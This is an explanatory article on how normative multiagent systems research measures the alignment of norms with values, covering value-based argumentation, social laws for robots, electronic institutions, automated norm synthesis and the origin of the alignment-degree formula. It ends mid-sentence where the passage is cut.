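# Value alignment as a measurable degree in normative multiagent systems research

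## What does it mean for a norm to be aligned with a value?

In research on multiagent systems, several autonomous agents (programs or people) act in a shared environment. "Value alignment" there is a calculable measure of how far a rule moves the system towards situations that are better according to a given value, such as equality or safety. *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) illustrates how a rule can do this with the example of income tax. If a worker has a sum of money x, payday leaves them with x plus the salary in a country without income tax, but x plus 0.8 of the salary in a country that taxes income at 20%. The tax changes the situation that results from being paid, and one can ask whether the new situation is better or worse for equality.

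The question has no answer for a single worker, because equality concerns at least two people. Suppose two workers start with nothing and earn 1,000 and 3,000 euros. After the tax they have 800 and 2,400. The gap has shrunk from 2,000 euros to 1,600, but the richer worker still has three times as much as the poorer one. So the tax increased equality if we measure it by the gap, but not if we measure it by the ratio. If the government then splits the 800 euros of revenue equally between them, they end with 1,200 and 2,800, and the ratio falls too.

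### Agents, states and paths

The word "agent" has no agreed definition. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2008), in the *Introduction* to their textbook *Multiagent Systems*, decline to define a multiagent system precisely because earlier answers contradict one another. They loosely describe it as several autonomous entities with diverging information, diverging interests, or both. Their example of an agent is a program that shops online for its owner. It tracks goods across several sites and buys some at attractive prices, so it needs to represent its owner's tastes and budget, as well as the other agents it will meet, such as rival bidders in an auction.

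A state is a description of the world at one moment. In the salary example, it records how much money each person has. An action, such as paying a salary, takes the world from one state to the next. Sierra and colleagues describe a world as a set of states, a set of actions, and a list of transitions between states, each labelled with the action that causes it. Computer scientists call this a labelled transition system. A path is a sequence of transitions, each starting in the state where the previous one ended, so twelve paydays in a row make a path of twelve transitions. Paths matter because a rule's effect often appears late. For example, a small difference in how much two people can save each month becomes a large difference in wealth after thirty years.

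A norm is a rule that obliges, forbids or permits actions, or changes their consequences. Income tax is of the last kind, since it only changes what happens when someone is paid. Applying a norm to a world produces a second world with some different transitions and perhaps some new states, and Sierra and colleagues look for alignment in this second world.

Norms usually apply together, and researchers call the whole set in force at once a norm system. *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2022) uses a system of four norms as its running example, with one norm each for the tax rates, the redistribution of the proceeds to the population, the chance of catching tax evaders, and the fine. No single norm determines how anyone's wealth changes. In the example of the two workers above, the tax alone left the proportion between them unchanged,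 but a refund in equal shares changed it. A norm's effect on a value can therefore depend on which other norms are in force.

### Rules that someone issues and habits that spread

In ordinary English, a norm can be a rule or simply what most people do, and research on agents has a branch for each meaning. Researchers call rules issued by an authority prescriptive norms, and habits that spread among people conventions. *A systematic review of norm emergence in multi-agent systems* (Cordova, Taverner and colleagues, 2024) gives traffic laws as an example of prescriptive norms, since an authority issues them, writes them down and attaches formal penalties. The handshake is a convention, which people pick up from one another and keep to because it makes dealings easier. The review places social norms somewhere between the two. For example, no law requires people to give up a bus seat to an elderly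 passenger, but other passengers expect it.

Researchers who study conventions typically start with agents that follow no common rule, let them interact repeatedly, and watch whether one behaviour takes over. The researchers choose how many agents must adopt a behaviour before it counts as a norm. Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget (2019), in *Norm emergence in multiagent systems*, find that most of the studies they review use a threshold of 90% of the population, while an earlier survey found thresholds from 35% to 100%. They also raise a doubt about this approach, since such agents usually have no concept of a norm. The agents repeat whatever action has given them the best results, and the researcher concludes that a norm has emerged.

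The two are not as separate as the labels suggest. Conte and Castelfranchi, in *From conventions to prescriptions. Towards an integrated view of norms* (1999), criticised the literature for treating norms as one or the other, and tried to describe how a perceived regularity becomes a norm. As Morris-Martin and colleagues summarise the proposal, agents comply because they come to believe that a behaviour is required, and their compliance spreads the belief. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) also describes hybrid designs, in which the designer supplies a first set of norms and the agents develop it further through interaction. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) still sorts the field into the same two strands, and places its own model, which contains no explicit rules, sanctions or values, in the strand that studies emergence.

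Montes and Sierra restrict the word "norm" to prescriptions. This suits their purpose because a designer can replace one prescriptive norm with another, so it is useful to know which better promotes a value. One could probably score a convention in much the same way, since it also makes some paths more likely than others, but no one can enact a convention.

A designer who issues a norm must also decide how to handle disobedience. One option is to regiment the norm, which means building the system so that the forbidden action is impossible. For example, an auction site can use a form that rejects any bid above a limit. The other option is to leave the action possible, detect violations and punish them. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in a programming language for norms. An agent named alice has three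 seconds to bring about a certain result. If she fails and is not in an emergency, she incurs a fine. Under a further condition, a second agent, bob, must then apply the fine within two seconds or be removed from the system.

*Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) explains that regimentation closes some paths altogether, whereas a sanction leaves them open and works like a fine on agents who take them. One drawback of regimentation, mentioned in *Governing Governance* (2017), is that a regimented speed limit would stop a driver who needs to break it in an emergency. Morris-Martin and colleagues cite a stronger argument by Bench-Capon and Modgil that a system whose agents always comply because their programmers left them no choice does not operate through norms at all. Enforcement also requires monitoring. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026)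 points out that automated checks of building codes examine a design once, before construction, while a population of agents that makes decisions every day needs continuous checking.

Montes and Sierra treat a regimented norm as the limiting case of an enforced norm, where the probability of detection is 1. This is convenient but not quite exact, because an agent who is certain to be caught can still break the rule and accept the penalty. They concede that most real-life rules are not regimented, though regimentation is often feasible in virtual environments, and they assume it in their own example to avoid modelling how agents decide. Without this assumption, a researcher must guess how agents will behave before measuring a norm's effect. If people can evade a tax, for example, its effect on equality depends on how many of them do.

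### What the field takes from Schwartz

For their account of values, these researchers drew on social psychology, especially Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. In *Understanding values*, Schwartz (2022) gives six features that all values share. They are beliefs linked to feeling; they refer to desirable goals; they apply across different actions and situations; they serve as standards for judging actions, policies, people and events; each person ranks them by importance; and their relative importance guides that person's actions.

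Montes and Sierra build on four points from this theory: values are concepts or beliefs, they apply across situations, they refer to desirable goals, and they serve as criteria for evaluation. They leave out the link with feeling, understandably, since a program has little use for it. They also leave out the ranking of values, which other work in the field treats separately as a "value system", the relative importance that a person, agent or group gives to several values. Sierra and colleagues assume that every society adopts a finite set of values, orders them, and designs norms to encourage behaviour in line with them.

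The most useful of the four features for measurement is that values apply across situations. European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) illustrates this with obedience and honesty, which may matter at work or school, in sport, business and politics, and among friends or strangers. Schwartz uses this feature to distinguish values from norms, which usually concern specific actions, objects or situations. For example, a tax rate concerns only income, while equality has no particular subject until someone applies it to one.

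To judge whether a norm is aligned with a value, someone has to say what the value means in the case at hand. Montes and Sierra write that equality can mean the effective redistribution of wealth in tax policy, while between partners at home it might mean an even split of the chores. *Human Values in Multi-Agent Systems* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2023) describes a system for communities whose members help one another. In that system, fairness meant that no member asks for significantly more help than they have volunteered. A designer can turn this into a condition that a computer can check, such as keeping requests at or below 125% of the help given. A value grounding is a function that scores the states or behaviours of one setting in this way, so the same value has different groundings in different settings.

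Schwartz also lists ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. This list matters less for research on alignment. Equality and fairness, which supply most of the examples above, are not on it under those names, and Osman and d'Inverno regard any fixed list as a limitation, since it may not suit the setting and leaves no room for values to change. Schwartz's account of conflict between values does apply to alignment. He arranges the ten in a circle according to how compatible they are, and an action that serves power, for example, tends to work against universalism. A norm is therefore unlikely to be equally aligned with every value.

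Montes and Sierra borrow from Schwartz, whose values are personal motivations that include power and hedonism. They nevertheless speak of moral values and of outcomes that are "ethically compliant". Their scoring method does not ensure that the values are moral or the outcomes ethical. A norm that concentrated power could correctly score very well on the value of power.

### A sign, a size and a judge

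Alignment is a relation between a norm and a value, so a claim that the 20% tax is aligned has to name the value. The same tax may promote equality but demote a value that favours keeping what one earns. The degree of alignment for each pair is a number, usually between -1 and 1. It is positive if the norm promotes the value and negative if the norm demotes it, and its distance from zero shows how strongly. Sierra and colleagues calculate it by averaging how much better or worse each state is than the one before, with respect to the value, over the steps of all the paths possible under the norm.

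Both Sierra and colleagues and Montes and Sierra take an explicitly consequentialist view, in which a norm's outcomes determine whether it serves a value. The norm's wording and its drafters' intentions are not part of the score. For example, a law passed in the name of equality gets a negative score if incomes become less equal under it.

The degree of alignment also depends on who judges the states. In the definition by Sierra and colleagues, every preference and every degree of alignment carries the label of a particular agent, human or software. In their example, someone who values equality between women and men prefers states in which both receive the same salaries and parental leave, and does not care, as far as this value is concerned, whether engineers earn between 40,000 and 50,000 euros. Another person might weigh pay and leave differently, or consider something else, and correctly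 calculate a different degree of alignment for the same norm. Montes and Sierra drop the label and give the system's designer complete control over what each value means, which produces one number for everybody, though that number still depends on the designer's judgment.

Research on normative multiagent systems assesses the alignment of norms rather than of the agents they govern. Montes and Sierra consider this practical because whoever runs a platform where agents interact often did not build them and cannot inspect their reasoning, but can set the rules. Osman and d'Inverno observe that researchers have accordingly reduced the question of whether a multiagent system is aligned to whether its norms are. A shopping agent designed only to save its owner money can therefore take part in a system that scores highly on fairness without becoming any less selfish. In AI safety research, by contrast,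 alignment is a property of the AI system itself, which is aligned if it pursues what its designers, its users or humanity intend or value.

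## How did software agents argue about values before alignment was measured?

Before anyone scored norms against values, researchers interested in legal reasoning had made values part of how a software agent decides what to do. They started from disagreements that facts cannot settle. Some people want higher taxes to promote equality, and others want lower taxes to promote enterprise. In *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003), Bench-Capon points out that the two sides may accept each other's predictions and regard both equality and enterprise as good, but still disagree because they rank the two differently. He built a formal model of the legal philosopher Chaïm Perelman's idea that an argument's force depends on its audience.

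### Arguments and attacks

The model extends Phan Minh Dung's abstract argumentation framework, which consists of a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which others. The framework is abstract because it leaves out the content of the arguments.

A set of arguments is a position that someone could reasonably hold if no member attacks another and, whenever an outside argument attacks a member, some member attacks it back. Dung called such a set a preferred extension if nobody can add to it without breaking one of these conditions. When no chain of attacks loops back on itself, a preferred extension is easy to find by accepting every argument that nothing attacks, discarding the arguments that these attack, and repeating with what remains. A loop can produce more than one preferred extension. If two arguments attack only each other, for example, there are two, and the framework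 gives no reason to choose either.

In Dung's framework, an accepted argument always defeats the arguments it attacks. Bench-Capon considers this right for questions of fact but wrong for questions about what to do. He therefore adds a set of values, a function *val* that gives the value each argument promotes, and a set of audiences, each of which is a ranking of the values. An argument x defeats an argument y for an audience if x attacks y and the audience does not rank val(y) above val(x), so an attack between arguments that promote the same value always succeeds.

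Deleting the failed attacks leaves an ordinary argumentation framework for that audience. It has exactly one preferred extension if the audience ranks all the values and no loop of attacks consists entirely of arguments for the same value. Any loop involving different values must include an argument for a lower-ranked value that attacks an argument for a higher-ranked one. That attack fails, which breaks the loop.

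An argument is objectively acceptable if every audience accepts it, and subjectively acceptable if only some do. "Objectively" here means only that audiences accept the argument however they rank the values.

### Hal, Carla and the insulin

Bench-Capon illustrates the model with a case from legal theory. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin in an accident that is not his fault. Before he falls into a coma, he enters the house of Carla, another diabetic, while she is out and uses some of her insulin. The questions are whether Hal was justified and whether he must compensate Carla. The table shows which of four arguments each audience accepts.

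| Argument | Value | Attacks | Life ranked first | Property ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity: people may use another's property to save their own life | Life | None of the others | Accept | Accept |
| Ownership: it is wrong to infringe another's property rights | Property | Necessity | Accept | Reject |
| Compensation: if Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights | Property | Ownership | Reject | Accept |
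| Poverty: Hal may take the insulin even if he cannot pay, since nobody should die for being poor | Life | Compensation | Accept | Accept |

If we first ignore the values, we accept the poverty argument because nothing attacks it, and it defeats compensation. Ownership then has no attacker left, so it defeats necessity. This means Hal was wrong to take the insulin, which is odd because the poverty argument was meant to help him.

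For an audience that ranks life first, poverty again defeats compensation, and ownership again survives. But ownership's attack on necessity fails, because ownership promotes property and necessity promotes life. This audience accepts that Hal infringed Carla's rights, but that he was justified and owes her nothing. For an audience that ranks property first, poverty's attack on compensation fails. Compensation then defeats ownership, since both promote property, and nothing is left to defeat necessity. This audience accepts that Hal was justified but must pay. The two audiences therefore agree that Hal was justified in taking the insulin, and disagree only about whether he must pay for it.

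A further argument can undo this agreement. Suppose someone objects that Hal endangered Carla's life by using her supply. This objection promotes life, as necessity does, so its attack on necessity succeeds for both audiences unless another argument defeats the objection. The compensation argument can attack the objection, on the ground that Carla is not in danger if Hal compensates her properly, but that attack succeeds only for people who rank property above life. Strangely, only they can now accept that Hal was justified in saving his own life.

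The objection also fails if Carla had plenty of insulin. Bench-Capon represents this by treating fact as an extra value that every audience must rank first, because ranking life above the facts would be wishful thinking. If nobody knows how much insulin she had, a critic who ranks life first among the other values can still reject Hal's defence by assuming that she had little. It is therefore best to settle the facts before arguing about values.

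The model assumes that the parties already agree on which arguments exist and which attack which, and that each argument promotes only one value. The number of possible rankings also grows quickly with the number of values. Two values allow two rankings, but Schwartz's ten would allow 3,628,800, and in the worst case a program must check them all to establish that an argument is objectively acceptable. Bench-Capon expects most disputes to involve few values, and he shows that a program can usually ignore much of the framework.

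### How an action comes to promote a value

In the insulin case, someone assigned a value to each argument by hand. In *Value-based Argumentation*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon explain how an agent can derive the values from a description of its options, using a template for arguments about action. Whoever makes the argument describes the present situation, proposes an action, predicts the resulting situation, and names a goal it would meet and a value that the goal serves. For example, an agent arguing for the 20% income tax could describe two workers with unequal pay, predict what each would keep after the tax, and name a narrower gap as the goal and equality as the value.

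The template comes with critical questions, originally sixteen and later seventeen, each of which is a way to attack the argument. An objector can dispute the circumstances or the consequences, or ask whether a different action would promote the same value, whether the action has a side effect that demotes another value, or whether the value is legitimate. An objector can also ask whether the goal promotes the value. In the tax example, they could use this question to point out that the ratio between the two incomes would stay the same.

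To let a program generate these arguments, Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe the world as states connected by transitions. Each transition is a joint action, a refinement they introduced in *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action*. A joint action combines one action by every agent involved, because the result of what one agent does often depends on the others. A function δ labels each transition for each value: δ(q, q′, v) is + if moving from state q to q′ promotes v, − if it demotes v, and = if it does neither.

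One example is an old puzzle in which a farmer must cross a river with a dog, a chicken and a bag of seeds, in a boat that holds him and one of the three. If he leaves them alone together, the dog will eat the chicken, or the chicken will eat the seeds. The farmer cares most about keeping his possessions, then about making progress, and least about his friendship with the dog. At every step he picks the action that does best by this ranking, without planning ahead. He takes the chicken over and returns alone. Now he could take either the seeds or the dog, and both would be progress, so the puzzle has two solutions and an ordinary search gives no reason to prefer either. The farmer takes the dog, because that also promotes friendship.

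The labels don't specify what it means to promote a value, and agents may disagree about that too. *States, goals and values* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2016) later added a way to record such differences. Van der Weide and colleagues addressed them by treating a value as a preference order, so that equality, for example, is an ordering of states from less to more equal. Sierra and colleagues call this definition similar to their own and explain that it was meant to let agents argue when they disagree about a value's meaning.

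### When to break a norm

An agent that can argue about actions can also consider whether to obey a norm. Bench-Capon and Modgil argue in *Norms and Extended Argumentation Frameworks* that norms emerge from value-based practical reasoning. If so, an agent can go back to the values behind a norm when obeying it would defeat the norm's purpose.

For example, the British rule that drivers keep to the left serves both safety and progress. A driver stuck behind a broken-down lorry can obey the rule by waiting, but this demotes progress. If the opposite lane is empty, pulling out promotes progress and endangers nobody, so the argument for breaking the rule holds whichever value the driver ranks first. If a car is approaching, pulling out puts safety at risk, and only a driver who ranks progress above safety would do it. Driving along the pavement would also break the rule but could endanger pedestrians,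 so the driver can use the same comparison to decide both when and how to break the rule.

Bench-Capon and Modgil represent exceptions by allowing an argument to attack an attack. In this example, "the law says keep left" attacks the argument for pulling out, and "this lane is blocked and the other is empty" attacks that attack. The driver can pull out and still think the law is good.

This kind of justification is only as good as the agent's ranking, since a reckless ranking would justify reckless driving. But it addresses what to do in a particular situation, which a degree of alignment does not. Even if keeping left scored very highly on safety and progress over all possible journeys, the driver would still not know what to do about the lorry.

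### From labels to numbers

Some researchers instead built numbers into the agent. *No Pizza for You* (2017), by Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, describes a simple robot that orders and serves meals to an elderly person. It chooses among ready-made plans, which its programmer has annotated with their effects on the user's values. Eating a frozen meal adds 10 points to health, while pizza subtracts 5 and toast subtracts 10. Choosing pizza adds 20 points to the value of following the user's wishes, and fetching it on foot from the local shop in good weather adds 4 to health.

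For each value v, the robot keeps a target T(v) and a current level S(v), which falls over time if nothing promotes the value. The importance of v at any moment is

CI(v) = sal(v, g) × f(T(v) − S(v)),

where sal(v, g) is the weight of v for the goal g that the robot is pursuing, and f is a function that the designer chooses. The robot selects a plan by a weighted sum over the values. After a week of pizza, health could be so far below its target that the frozen meal wins, even if the user would still prefer pizza. A fixed ranking cannot produce this change of priorities. On the other hand, the sum requires points of health and points of wealth to be comparable, and a ranking does not.

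Sierra and colleagues, who apply numbers to norms, acknowledge that the argumentation scheme labels transitions much as they do, though for a different purpose, which is to let agents reason explicitly about plans, goals and values. They replace the labels +, − and = with a number between -1 and 1 for each pair of states. The sign gives the same information as the label, and the size shows how strongly the transition promotes or demotes a value. A refund of one euro and a refund of a thousand might both earn a +, but they can get different numbers.

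The size of a gain or loss also matters for trade-offs. In the insulin case, an audience that ranks life first dismisses every attack based on property, however small the threat to life and however large the loss of property. With numbers, a large loss on one value can outweigh a small gain on another. This assumes that values are commensurable, and Sierra and colleagues concede that their consequentialism eventually commits them to that assumption.

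A numerical score also doesn't show the reasons behind it. If a tax scores 0.3 for equality, a critic can dispute the value grounding or the predicted transitions, but must first find them in the calculation. An argument built on the template states the circumstances, consequences, goal and value as separate claims, with a list of ways to challenge each.

### Do these methods need access to the agents?

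Montes and Sierra acknowledge that such approaches are transparent and easy to explain. They object that these methods require a lot of explicitly encoded information and complete access to the agents' inner workings, which a platform's host often lacks.

The point about access is sound if the aim is to make the agents themselves reason about values, since an auction site cannot install a ranking of values in a stranger's shopping agent. But it does not count against value-based argumentation in general, because people can evaluate the arguments about Hal and Carla without looking inside either agent. The site's owner could use the same template to argue for or against a proposed rule. A ranking can also come from outside an agent. Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe legal systems in which researchers derived value preferences from past court decisions and applied them to new cases.

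Scoring norms does not entirely avoid the problem either. Unless the norms are regimented, meaning that agents cannot break them, the designer still has to guess how agents will respond, and so makes assumptions about their hidden decision-making. The complaint about encoded information also applies to Montes and Sierra's own method, which needs a full description of the states, the norms and the meaning of each value. Their objection is strongest for an open platform with regimented norms, where the host controls the rules completely and the agents hardly at all.

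## How did research on regulating agents come to take up human values?

Computer scientists designed rules for groups of robots and software agents long before anyone scored such rules against human values. At first the rules were meant only to keep the agents out of one another's way. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) describes a plan to fill a new building at Stanford with about a hundred mobile robots. Each member of the department would program their own robot. Robots that worked perfectly alone could then collide, cause bottlenecks, or carry off objects that other robots needed.

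Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed governing robots that share a space by social laws, restrictions that every programmer obeys and can expect the others to obey. If every robot keeps to the right of the path, for example, no two robots meet head-on, so they don't need to negotiate. They proposed such laws because the alternatives had drawbacks. A single programmer could plan every robot's movements, but would have to control all of them and might have to start again whenever one joined or left. The robots could instead negotiate or call a central controller whenever two were about to collide, but in a busy building they might do little else.

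### Traffic laws for robots

Shoham and Tennenholtz worked out such laws for robots on an n-by-n grid. At each step a robot moves to a neighbouring point or stays where it is, and from time to time it receives a destination. Even if the robots cannot sense one another, a law can prevent every collision by making them all circulate along one fixed route through the whole grid. This is very slow. On a 1,000-by-1,000 grid, a robot whose destination is the point just behind it must travel 999,999 steps.

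A better law is possible if each robot can detect others one point away. This law adds a coarser grid of one-way streets over the first, gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrives first, and sets a route into, through and out of each block. If there are few robots relative to the size of the grid, a trip that would take t steps on an empty grid takes roughly t + 2n. When n is 1,000, for example, a 1,000-step trip takes about 3,000 steps. The extra 2n steps come from a compulsory stop inside the destination block. If restarting takes 1.5 times as long as an ordinary step, the designer can drop this stop, and a trip then takes about 1.5 times as long as on an empty grid.

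A law must prevent collisions while still letting agents reach their goals, so a ban on all movement would not be enough. In Shoham and Tennenholtz's general model, the designer marks certain states as ones that agents may need to reach. A law is useful if, from any of these states, each agent can find a plan for reaching any other that works whatever the other agents do within the law. A stricter law makes the other agents more predictable but leaves each agent with fewer options. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that finding a useful law is NP-complete in general, which means that no known method is fast on every large case. They also identify conditions that make the problem easier, and note that a designer needs to solve it only once, before the system starts.

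This test reflects a value judgement that every agent should be able to reach its goals, but it does not evaluate the goals themselves. For example, a traffic law that helps robots stock a warehouse would be just as useful if they were stealing from it.

### Electronic institutions

Shoham and Tennenholtz assume that programmers obey the law, but that assumption would be naive in a marketplace open to anyone. Researchers at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA) in Barcelona developed electronic institutions for systems whose agents have different owners and may be selfish or even fraudulent. An electronic institution is software that stands between the agents and passes on only the messages that the rules allow. In *Engineering Multi-agent Systems as Electronic Institutions*, Sierra, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues (2004) take the idea of an institution from the economist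 Douglass North, who described institutions as the rules of the game in a society.

Their main example is a fish market. Pablo Noriega, a member of the group, had already analysed the fish market as an institution in his doctoral thesis. Auction houses near Mediterranean harbours traditionally sell the catch by calling out a high price and lowering it, at four quotes a second, until someone bids or the price falls so low that the house withdraws the lot. The winner can take some or all of the boxes in the lot, and the house auctions any left over in the next round. Buyers had to attend in person, so a company that wanted to bid in several ports needed a representative at each. The MASFIT system let software agents bid for absent buyers in several auctions at once.

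To build an institution like this, a designer first specifies the roles, such as buyer and auctioneer, because the rules apply to roles rather than to particular agents. The designer then divides the activity into scenes, which are meetings with a protocol that fixes which role may send which message, and when. In a bidding scene, for example, a buyer could bid while the price is falling but could not announce a new price. A map of the scenes shows how agents may move between them, so a buyer might have to register in one scene before entering the auction in another. The agents also need a common vocabulary, and rules that carry obligations from one scene to the next. For example, a winning bid could oblige the buyer to pay at the settlement desk.

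Designers enter all this in a graphical editor, test it on simulated agents, and load it into a platform named AMELI. AMELI records the current state, compares every message with the specification, and rejects the illegal ones, so a bid that arrives after the sale has closed has no effect. AMELI thus regiments the rules. Since it checks only messages, the designers don't need to know how the agents work, and anyone can write a buyer agent in any programming language.

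But a platform can block only the actions that pass through it. Noriega (2006), in *Fencing the Open Fields*, treats every action inside an institution as a message, and adds constitutive rules that define what each message counts as in the outside world. He compares this to a criminal trial, where people only make statements, but those statements can lead to an execution. Similarly, a bid counts as a commitment to buy real fish. AMELI can't make a buyer honour that commitment, so the fish markets planned to require buyers to sign a contract and provide guarantees before taking part.

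Values already influenced these designs. MASFIT's designers required that absent buyers receive the same information and chances to bid as the people in the room, a requirement one could reasonably call fairness. Noriega's other examples include Compranet, a procurement system that the Mexican federal government introduced gradually from 1996. One of its main aims was transparency, so it publishes calls for tender and winning bids, and keeps copies of the documents for audits and appeals. But it keeps bids secret until the government awards the contract, presumably because revealing them earlier would spoil the competition.

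However, the designers weighed these considerations themselves and did not record them in the software. An electronic institution has roles, scenes, a vocabulary and rules, but no component that records which value a rule serves or how well. A later designer who wanted to change the secrecy rule could see what it forbids but would have to look elsewhere for its purpose.

### Programs that write the rules

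Writing rules by hand is slow, and the automatic method that Shoham and Tennenholtz studied requires a full description of the system in advance. That requirement is a serious problem for open systems, whose members and possible states change over time. In *Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems* (2013), Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues presented IRON, a program that creates norms while the system is running.

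IRON starts with no norms and monitors the system for conflicts, such as collisions between simulated cars. When two cars collide, it compares the scene with the same scene one moment earlier and generates a norm that should prevent a repetition. The norm might oblige a car to stop if another car on its left is heading to the right. IRON then evaluates whether each norm is effective, meaning that conflicts rarely occur when cars obey it, and necessary, meaning that conflicts do occur when cars break it. Without occasional violations, IRON would have no evidence that a norm is needed. Morales and colleagues report that the program can cope with violation rates of up to 50%.

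IRON is also designed to keep the list of norms short. Suppose one norm requires a car to stop if there are cars to its left, in front and to its right, and another requires it to stop if there are cars to its left and in front but none to its right. IRON can replace both with a single norm that omits the condition about the right-hand side. If the broader norm performs badly, IRON can restore the narrower ones.

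In *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2017) look for norms that drivers would follow out of self-interest. Their program gives different norms to different cars and scores each car 1 if it drives on safely, 0.7 if it stops and avoids a collision, and 0 if it collides. Norms with higher average scores then spread through the population.

For example, suppose two cars meet at a junction, and half of all cars never give way while the other half give way to the right, which means that they stop when they are the car on the left. A car that gives way receives 0.7 whenever it is on the left. When it is on the right, it receives 1 if the other car stops and 0 if not, which is 0.5 on average. Its overall average, or fitness, is therefore 0.6. A car that never gives way does just as well on the right, but always collides on the left, so its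 fitness is 0.25. The average over all cars is 0.425. The share F of cars that use a norm n changes from one round to the next by the rule

F(n, t+1) = F(n, t) + F(n, t) × [f(n, t) − θ(t)],

where f is the fitness of the norm and θ is the average fitness. The share of cars that give way to the right therefore rises from 50% to 58.75% in one round.

A norm is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone follows it, nobody can do better by switching to another. Morales and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of a small junction with these rewards. In the situations where one of two cars had to stop, the population always settled on a stable norm that prevented collisions, either "give way to the right" (49% of the time) or "give way to the left" (51%).

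The two norms coordinate traffic equally well. But suppose people from one village always reach the junction from the left, and people from another always reach it from the right. Under "give way to the right", people from the first village do all the waiting. A norm's fitness adds up the results for both positions, so it would not show this inequality. A designer needs a reason to care about who waits, as well as whether anyone crashes, to notice it.

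### The turn to values

By this time, work on norms belonged to a larger programme called Agreement Technologies, which studies how software agents can reach agreements on behalf of people. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the name to Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings in the early 2000s. They credit Carles Sierra of the IIIA with developing the idea in a Spanish research project and later a European network. The programme combines several techniques in layers. A shared vocabulary lets agents understand one another, norms and organisational structures limit which agreements are valid, agents choose among the valid agreements through negotiation and argumentation, and trust records show whether agents keep their agreements.

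All the layers could work as intended and still produce an objectionable result. For example, two agents could properly negotiate the sale of someone's private messages and both keep to the deal. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues present values as a further requirement because people will not accept agreements that conflict with their ethical principles.

The call to take up values came earlier, and its immediate cause was social media. At a 2016 workshop on institutions and norms in agent systems, Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues presented *A manifesto for conscientious design of hybrid online social systems*, which told others in the field that they had a moral responsibility for the technology they had helped create. "Hybrid" systems are online platforms where people and software agents interact. The manifesto's main complaint is about "hidden agency", meaning features or side effects that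 a platform's owner or an outsider can exploit without the users being fully aware of them. In one of its examples, researchers collected and published the profiles of 70,000 users of the dating site OKCupid. They left out real names, but the details were intimate and easy to link to real people. A coordination norm would have been little help, since the users were not interfering with one another.

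The manifesto proposes that designers be thorough, mindful and responsible. Thoroughness means that the system correctly does what its designers intended. Mindfulness means that users can understand what the system does and adapt it to their needs. Responsibility covers duties to users and to society, such as privacy, fairness and accountability. The manifesto credits the influence of value-sensitive design, in which designers study the values of everyone a system affects and build those values in. It differs in relying on institutions, because it expects designers to turn values into norms that software applies. It keeps the fish market's assumption that the platform cannot see how its participants make decisions.

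The manifesto illustrates this with uHelp, an app for single parents who look after one another's children, shop for one another and lend one another things. The parents might value solidarity, which requires that help be free; reciprocity, which requires that nobody take without giving; and safety, which requires that only people with proper credentials collect a child from school. The members choose their norms together, and the designers want software to translate these norms into a formal language, update the app and enforce them. The IIIA built a prototype and tested it with users.

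Noriega and colleagues split such a system into three parts: the rules, the software that implements them, and the world in which people use it. Each part has to match the others. Even if the rule requires credentials and the app checks them correctly, the wrong person can still collect a child by borrowing a parent's phone. In *Ethical Online AI Systems through Conscientious Design* (2021), Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues called systems built on this model "online institutions" and presented them as a way to align behaviour on a platform with the values of the people it affects.

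The manifesto also describes its proposal as part of the "value alignment problem", and quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell's call for intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". It offers no such proof, and lists how values are associated with norms as one of the questions a formal model must answer. This is a large gap. The credentials rule seems to promote safety, but it also reduces the number of people who can collect a child. If it is so strict that a child has to wait alone outside the school, it might make the child less safe. The manifesto gives designers good reasons to consider such effects, but no method for working out whether the rule makes children safer overall.

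### From principles to a number

Sierra and colleagues proposed such a method and defined the degree of alignment in a 2019 workshop paper, which they posted online in 2021. Noriega co-wrote both this paper and the manifesto, and the new definition retains much of the older research. It assumes a regulated online system in which the state of the world changes only through admissible events and actions that comply with the rules. AMELI enforces this condition on a fish market, but the condition is much less plausible for a country, where people can evade a tax.

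The purpose of norms had changed, however. Under Shoham and Tennenholtz's definition, a social law is either useful or not, and giving way to the left and giving way to the right could both count as useful. With a degree of alignment, a designer can compare two norms that coordinate agents equally well and ask, for example, which is fairer to the two villages. The designer can also find that a norm that coordinates agents perfectly is bad for a particular value.

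Public money supported much of this work. The European Union funded the start of MASFIT, and a Spanish grant funded its continuation with AUTEC, the company that supplied technology to the auction houses. The manifesto acknowledges a European coordination project, SINTELNET, and a Spanish one, MILESS. By the 2020s, grants were also funding research on values. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues thank two Spanish programmes, VAE and EVASAI, both with European co-funding, for supporting their work on how software can learn what people value.

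The older projects got closer to practical use. By 2006 buyers were trying out a working version of MASFIT, although its commercial launch still depended on AUTEC's business plans. uHelp had been through field tests by the time of the manifesto. Both systems therefore reached users before the degree of alignment was defined. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, by contrast, tested their algorithms in two simulations, one of firefighting and one of drivers choosing routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's.

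## How is the degree of alignment calculated?

Sierra and colleagues define the degree of alignment as an average over the changes of state that can happen under a norm. Researchers have since proposed other formulas, partly because this average can give surprising results.

### From preferences to an average

The calculation starts with a preference function, Prf(s, s′), which assigns each pair of states a number between -1 and 1, positive if s′ is better than s. Sierra and colleagues require the function to depend only on properties of the states relevant to the value, but they leave the choice of function to whoever applies the method.

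The next step is to apply the norm, which produces the changed world that they call a normative world. The degree of alignment of a norm n with a value v is then

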